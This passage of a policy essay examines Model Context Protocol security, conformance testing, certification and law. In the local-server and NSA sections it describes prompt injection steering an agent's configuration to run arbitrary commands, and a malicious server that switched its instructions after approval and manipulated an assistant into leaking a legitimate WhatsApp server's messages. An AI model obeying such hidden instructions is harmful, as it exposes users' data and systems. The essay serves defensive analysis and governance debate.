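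Requiring logins also makes security checks harder. A company needs an account to check a server's tool descriptions for hidden instructions before its staff connect. In Sohail's sample, 83% of the reachable servers required a login. Sohail suggests a public log of tool descriptions, modelled on Certificate Transparency, so that a company could compare what a server sends with what its developer had published. Nobody has built or tested this for MCP. A log would expose a changed description, but somebody would still have to judge whether the text was harmful.

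### How quickly servers change version

Neither study reports how many servers support each version of MCP, and the best indirect evidence is automatic registration. According to Zhou and colleagues, it was a SHOULD in March 2025 but only a MAY by November, kept for compatibility with earlier versions. Months later, 46% of the OAuth servers they found still advertised it. Some of these may also have offered the newer method, so 46% is an upper limit on the share that depended on the old one.

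The maintainers deprecated automatic registration in July 2026, but the current draft of Model Context Protocol keeps it for login servers that do not support the replacement. Under the replacement, a client identifies itself with a web address where it publishes its permitted return addresses. This removes open registration, but anybody can publish such a page, so users still have to notice an unfamiliar name on the consent screen. A client that refused to use the old method could lose access to nearly half of the OAuth servers in the scan, so clients have a strong reason to keep supporting it. WorkOS reported in September that most published guides to MCP logins did not yet reflect the change.

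Zhou and colleagues blame some of the flaws on the speed of MCP's development, which went from no login requirements to a long list of them in about a year. That is a fair explanation for failures to follow rules introduced in late 2025, but a weaker one for PKCE, which by their account MCP had required of clients since March 2025. The scans came before the July 2026 revision, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) keeps the rules on PKCE, return addresses and "state" unchanged, so the measured failures would still count as failures today.

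### The dispute over local servers

In 2026 researchers and maintainers publicly disagreed about local stdio servers, which network scans cannot reach. The host starts such a server as a program on the same computer, using a command from a configuration. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* calls this design a critical vulnerability in MCP's official SDKs. If an application lets an outsider influence the configuration, for example through a web form or a prompt injection, the outsider can choose which command the computer runs.

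OX reports running commands on six live platforms and lists flaws in ten products. It estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable. It also got a malicious test server listed in nine of the eleven MCP registries it tried. OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the design. According to OX, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour expected, and said developers are responsible for sanitising what goes into the configuration.

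The Model Context Protocol maintainers take a similar view of stdio in their general security policy, which is not a reply to OX. They write that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that a malicious client fully controls any server it starts. The SDK does not protect either from the other, and anyone who wants isolation has to provide it. They still accept reports about stdio code that an attacker can reach through a remote connection, or that lets a program escape a sandbox.

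Stdio is meant to start programs, so it is hard to call that a bug in itself. The SDK has no way to determine whether the user, the application's developer or a stranger wrote the command it receives, and only the application can find out. This supports Anthropic's position that the check belongs in the application. OX, which sells a tool that detects this mistake, proposes that the SDKs run only approved commands. Its best argument is that only three of the ten products on its list had a fix when the list was published, while a safer default in the SDKs would have reached all developers as they updated.

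That would probably stop the crudest attacks, but OX lists a product whose approved-command check an attacker could bypass through the options of a permitted program. An approval prompt is not a dependable substitute either. OX says Windsurf was the only coding tool in which the attack needed no action from the user, and in the others the protection depended on the user noticing what they were about to allow.

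## Conformance tests, certification and law

OX Security could ask Anthropic for a safer default but could not require one. Large customers, trademark owners, regulators and judges have more power over software makers, and they sometimes measure products against a voluntary specification. To do that, they need a way to decide whether a product meets it.

### What MCP's tests cover

A conformance test puts a program through a scripted exchange and compares its messages with the specification. For example, the login server in MCP's conformance suite tests the issuer rule by giving the wrong name, and the client passes if it abandons the sign-in. Carleton, an engineer at Anthropic, describes the suite as tools for making SDKs compatible with each other (2026). The July 2026 specification was the first release for which the maintainers required new tests.

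The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* sets a testing requirement for SEPs, which are formal proposals to change MCP. If a proposal changes how programs behave towards each other, it cannot become final until the conformance test suite has a scenario for it and a sample implementation passes. Its supporters also have to list every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal, and either link each one to a check or give a reason for leaving it out. They may leave out requirements that another program cannot observe, such as what a client displays on the screen, and a proposal with only such requirements needs no scenario.

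The maintainers did not apply this requirement to proposals that were already final, so nobody had to write tests for MCP's original rules before they were carried into the current version. Those rules include that a human SHOULD be able to deny tool calls and that tool outputs MUST be sanitised.

*Conformance Coverage*, published in June 2026 by the developers of mcpkit, an independent MCP library, contains the suite's records for 12 proposals. The records list 159 requirements. The suite had checks for 79, excluded 78 and had yet to test two. The maintainers had replaced 18 of the excluded requirements or moved them to an extension. Most of the others concern behaviour that does not show up in messages.

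| Requirement | Tested? | Reason for leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| A client rejects a sign-in answer from the wrong issuer | Yes | |
| A server rejects a progress string that a client has altered | Yes | |
| A server accepts a progress string only once, where that matters | No | The tester cannot tell which servers need this |
| A client keeps its refresh tokens confidential | No | Storage is internal to the client |
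| A server applies suitable access controls | No | Messages do not show whether they are suitable |
| A client tells the user why registration failed | No | This concerns the user interface |
| A gateway returns an error if its validation fails | No | The suite tests only clients and servers |

None of the 79 checks concerns whether a person approved an action, or whether a tool's output contained a hidden instruction.

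The tests for older features have a similar gap. Under the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, when a server asks the user a question, the client MUST show which server is asking, offer a clear way to decline, and get the user's consent before opening a web address. In the test results that the MCP Java SDK developers published in April 2026, ten server checks concerned such questions, five on default values and five on lists of options. None of them tested whether the user could decline. The suite did have two security scenarios for servers, which test whether a server on the user's computer rejects requests from a malicious website.

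A person can test MCP's consent rules by opening the client, triggering a question, and looking for the server's name and a "decline" button. MCP's maintainers chose automated tests instead. Any developer can run these in minutes, but they only exchange messages with the client, so they can't check what appears on the screen.

### What a perfect score shows

Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* sorts SDKs into three tiers. An SDK must pass 100% of the conformance tests for Tier 1 and 80% for Tier 2. Tier 1 developers must also support new features before each release and fix critical bugs within seven days. If a Tier 1 SDK fails any test for four weeks in a row, the working group in charge may move it down.

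The ranking seems to influence what developers work on. In August 2026 an audit put the official PHP SDK in Tier 3 because its client passed only 10 of 50 scenarios. Of the 40 failures, 38 concerned authorisation. MCP PHP SDK's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* now puts fixing the authorisation failures first because they block both higher tiers. The Ruby SDK rose to Tier 2 and then Tier 1 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Ranking SDKs is also an efficient way to reach other developers, since the Model Context Protocol maintainers count close to half a billion downloads a month for the Tier 1 SDKs alone.

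But the same audit gave the PHP SDK's server 67 out of 67, so a perfect score means little unless readers know whether it covers the client or the server. The 80% threshold also counts every scenario equally, so an SDK could fail any ten of 50 client scenarios and still meet it, even if all ten tested login security.

The pass rate covers only scored tests. The *Conformance evidence* document for attesto_mcp_server reports results for 50 scenarios that the server's developers selected. The suite scored 37, and the server passed them all. It failed nine of the 13 unscored scenarios, with 30 failed checks in total. These failures were acceptable because all nine scenarios concerned an optional extension that the product does not offer. The developers describe their results as evidence and "not a certification", which is more careful than reporting only a 100% pass rate.

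A client or server that breaks a SHOULD gets a warning, not a failure. Even for MUSTs, a perfect score does not rule out gaps like those Sun and colleagues found in the Python and TypeScript SDKs, both now in Tier 1.

A Tier 1 rating is therefore evidence that an SDK can exchange messages correctly and resist certain attacks on logins, but not evidence about the application built on it. The assistant that opened the password file could have been built on a Tier 1 SDK, and its harmful call would have passed every test of message format.

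Carleton also introduced hosted tests for clients and servers already in use. These could eventually catch some of the faults that Zhou and colleagues found in live sign-ins. According to mcpkit's June records, however, the tests for login servers checked only the server's description of itself and did not attempt a sign-in. A login server that advertised PKCE but didn't enforce it would have passed.

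### Certification marks

Any developer can run the Model Context Protocol (MCP) conformance tests and publish the result. MCP's *SDKs Tiering System* allows badges that show the result as a percentage. A certification mark is stricter, because its owner can refuse it to products that fail.

Wi-Fi is the best-known example in networking. The engineering association IEEE writes the technical standard, 802.11, but doesn't test products. A separate industry group, the Wi-Fi Alliance, owns the Wi-Fi trademarks. To print the "Wi-Fi CERTIFIED" logo on a router, a manufacturer has to join the alliance, and the router has to pass the alliance's tests. Uncertified routers remain legal to sell, but many shops and corporate buyers look for the logo.

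The alliance has used the logo to spread security features. It made WPA2, a stronger form of encryption, compulsory for newly certified products in 2006, and did the same for its successor, WPA3, in 2020. In Schiller's terms, these rules covered what makers must implement, and the owner of a certified router could still switch encryption off.

Certification also spread a serious security flaw. From 2007 the alliance certified a feature that let people connect a device by typing an eight-digit PIN, and certified routers had to support it. The last digit was a checksum, which left 10^7 possible PINs. But the programme required routers to confirm the first four digits separately from the rest, so an attacker needed at most 10^4 + 10^3 = 11,000 guesses. Routers were therefore vulnerable even when their makers had followed the requirements correctly. The researcher Stefan Viehböck published the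 flaw in 2011.

A government can go further and make passing a conformance test a condition of sale, as it does for radio equipment that might interfere with other users. The requirement then also applies to manufacturers that do not care about a certification logo.

Certification for agents is at an early stage. In July 2026, an OpenID Foundation community group and the research company Gartner arranged tests of whether different companies' MCP login products work together. OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) explains that customers expect the same security whichever products they combine. The tests were a conference demonstration, and no licence depended on passing them. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents, offers a certificate called AIUC-1, which covers how a company builds and controls its agent and includes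 tests of the agent itself. An insurer has a good reason to test carefully, because a worthless certificate would cost it money, but it also earns money from selling policies. Visa's list of approved agents is closer to a licence, because shops can turn away an agent that isn't on it.

A certification mark could cover some of what MCP's automated tests leave out. A laboratory could install an assistant with its default settings, ask it to delete a file, and check whether a confirmation box appears. It could also run the assistant on pages with hidden instructions and count how often the assistant follows them. These tests would not show whether customers read the box, and the assistant's maker could change the model the day after the test. A certified agent would therefore need frequent retesting, more than a certified router does.

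### American guidance

Governments can influence a specification's users without passing a law. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, published guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026. The guidance is mainly for national security systems and defence contractors, but anyone may use it.

NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes MCP's security as "highly dependent on implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". It quotes MCP's own statement that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The agency also notes that a server can often change what it does after the user has approved it, without needing approval again. In its example, an attack on WhatsApp users, researchers built a malicious MCP server that looked harmless when installed and changed its instructions after its second use. It then manipulated the assistant into revealing messages from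 a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server.

The agency advises organisations to go beyond the specification by running tools in sandboxes, treating every tool's output as untrusted and logging each call with its exact parameters. It also recommends adding signatures and expiry times to sensitive messages, so that a server could refuse altered or repeated ones. Some of the criticism is out of date because the July revision removed the sessions that an attacker could hijack.

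None of this guidance binds private companies, but a government department can make it compulsory for suppliers by copying it into a contract. It also makes it harder for companies to claim ignorance. The law firm Reed Smith has already summarised the guidance for businesses.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards for the American government, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards and protocols developed in the open, and to fund research on agents' security and identity. NIST also asked companies to comment on how to identify an agent and limit what it is authorised to do. NIST cannot fine anyone, but legislators can give its documents legal effect. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through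 an internal review and substantially follows NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a comparable one.

### Harmonised standards in the EU

The EU's AI Act connects standards to law more directly. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from Europe's official standards bodies. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

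A company may ignore a harmonised standard and show in some other way that it complies with the law. This is often expensive and uncertain, so the standard has more force than its voluntary status suggests. If a harmonised standard required a recruitment system to let a person overrule every rejection, a maker that left this out would not automatically break the law, but it would have to convince a regulator that its alternative was good enough.

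The standards are late. The Commission wanted them by April 2025, but the first to reach public comment, on quality management, did so that October. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, partly because companies still had no standards to follow.

The Commission's request covers ten subjects, including human oversight, record-keeping and cybersecurity. None is a protocol for connecting agents to tools or to each other. MCP could not become a harmonised standard as it stands, because the foundation that hosts it is not one of the official European standards bodies. Those bodies could refer to MCP in a standard of their own, but they would then have to decide how to handle its softer rules. A presumption of conformity based on a rule like "implement proper access controls" would give companies legal protection for doing very little.

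The standard on human oversight probably matters more for agents than any protocol standard will, because it can set requirements for the whole product, including the screen and the person using it. But it will apply only to high-risk uses, which usually won't include an assistant that summarises web pages for a private user.

### How a SHOULD becomes a duty of care

Courts can give a recommendation legal force after something has gone wrong. In American negligence law, a company that owes somebody a duty of care has to take reasonable precautions, and a published standard helps a court decide what was reasonable. Whether the company followed its industry's usual practice is evidence of whether it was negligent, but it isn't conclusive.

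*The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 appeals court decision, concerned two tugboats that had each lost a barge of coal in a storm. Their captains had missed a weather warning because the tugs had no working radio receivers. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

Suppose an assistant's maker removes the confirmation box, and a hidden instruction then leads to the theft of a user's savings. The user's lawyer could cite MCP's SHOULD and the NSA's guidance as evidence that the maker knew of the danger and that a precaution was available. Bradner's definition doesn't require the maker to disclose its reasons for ignoring a SHOULD, but in a lawsuit the lawyer can demand the maker's documents. If they contain no reasons, the maker will have trouble arguing that it chose carefully.

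The maker might still win. In 1947 the judge who had decided the tugboat case, Learned Hand, suggested comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < PL. This assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm completely. If it prevents only a share e of such harm, the comparison becomes

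B < ePL.

As an invented example, suppose each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of losing €5,000 in this way, so PL is €5, and any precaution costs €2 per user. For e, the table uses the rates from Anthropic's experiment, 13.6% for its testers and 89% for its automated check.

| Precaution | Expected loss it prevents | Cost | Leaving it out is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation box | 0.136 × €5 = €0.68 | €2 | reasonable |
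| Automated check | 0.89 × €5 = €4.45 | €2 | negligent |

A court that reasoned this way might excuse a maker for omitting the precaution that MCP recommends, but hold it liable for omitting one that MCP's tools page never mentions. A SHOULD would then be a starting point for the argument but would not decide it.

The user would face other obstacles. Terms of service often limit what a company has to pay, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses outside a contract. The user would also have to prove that the hidden text caused the loss, which the messages alone may not show.

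The EU's new product liability rules will soon give European consumers another route. They treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement in law. A MUST in a voluntary specification does not count as one, though a judge may still consider it when deciding what safety people were entitled to expect. The rules cover injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not every financial loss. They also exempt free, open-source software shared outside a business, so someone who writes a hobby server is unlikely to be liable under them.

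A contract is a simpler way to enforce a safety requirement. A bank that buys an assistant can require it to ask before sending data to anyone outside the bank. If the assistant doesn't ask, the supplier has broken the contract, even if the supplier carefully weighed the alternatives. The bank could also require the supplier to follow every SHOULD in a named version of MCP, which would make those recommendations binding without changing the specification. Card networks make PCI DSS binding in much the same way, and experience with PCI DSS suggests that the bank should also check the supplier's compliance itself.

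### Who should write the rules

Supporters of industry standards argue that the engineers who build a technology understand its faults best and can correct them quickly. MCP's record partly supports this. Its maintainers fixed several security flaws in the login process within two years of its launch, while the EU's standards missed their deadline. The comparison is a little unfair, because the European bodies have to consult the public and seek agreement among many countries. The flaws in live MCP servers also suggest that moving quickly has drawbacks.

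Critics object that deciding how much risk a user should bear, or when a machine may act without asking, is a public matter and not just an engineering one. The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2021 that much of the real rule-making under the AI Act would happen in standards bodies, which voters cannot hold to account. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the Act's standards came from companies or consultancies.

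MCP's process is only partly open to outsiders. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* let anyone draft a proposal and require the author to record dissenting opinions. A working group must then sponsor the proposal, or the maintainers close it after 180 days. Proposals outside the maintainers' priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard. A consumer organisation that wanted to change the SHOULD on human approval to a MUST could join the discussion, but it would have to persuade people who mostly build agents for a living. It would also have to keep a volunteer involved for months alongside engineers whose employers pay them to attend.

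One reply is that elected governments still set the goals and can reject a standard that fails to meet them. Courts provide another check. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In 2024 it overturned the Commission's refusal to give campaigners free access to four of them, mostly on toy safety, which makes it easier to argue that people should have free access to the rules that protect them. Standards bodies can also sometimes be held liable, even when their rules are voluntary. In 1996 New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which had not recommended an available screening test before a patient caught HIV from a transfusion. However, this was one state's decision, and the association had unusual influence over its members.

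Another objection is that companies concentrate on whatever the tests measure. In an extreme case, Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Nobody has accused an MCP developer of anything similar. The more ordinary danger is that a customer sees "100%" and assumes that the tests covered consent. MCP's maintainers reply that the list of exclusions makes such gaps visible, and that a proposal with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions should prompt questions. Under their rules, a requirement can also become final even if no program can test it, so the tests need not push such requirements out of the specification. But an SDK's developers gain nothing in the rankings by helping applications meet an untestable requirement, and few customers will read the list of exclusions.

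In September 2026, PYMNTS reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body for testing and auditing AI, but disagreed over who should evaluate models and how often. *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 22 November 2026) reported that AI rivals were working together on protocols for agents because they considered it essential that agents can communicate. The companies' interests largely coincide on compatibility, but a shared rule about when an agent has to stop and ask would be harder to negotiate, since the first company to relax it could sell a more convenient product.
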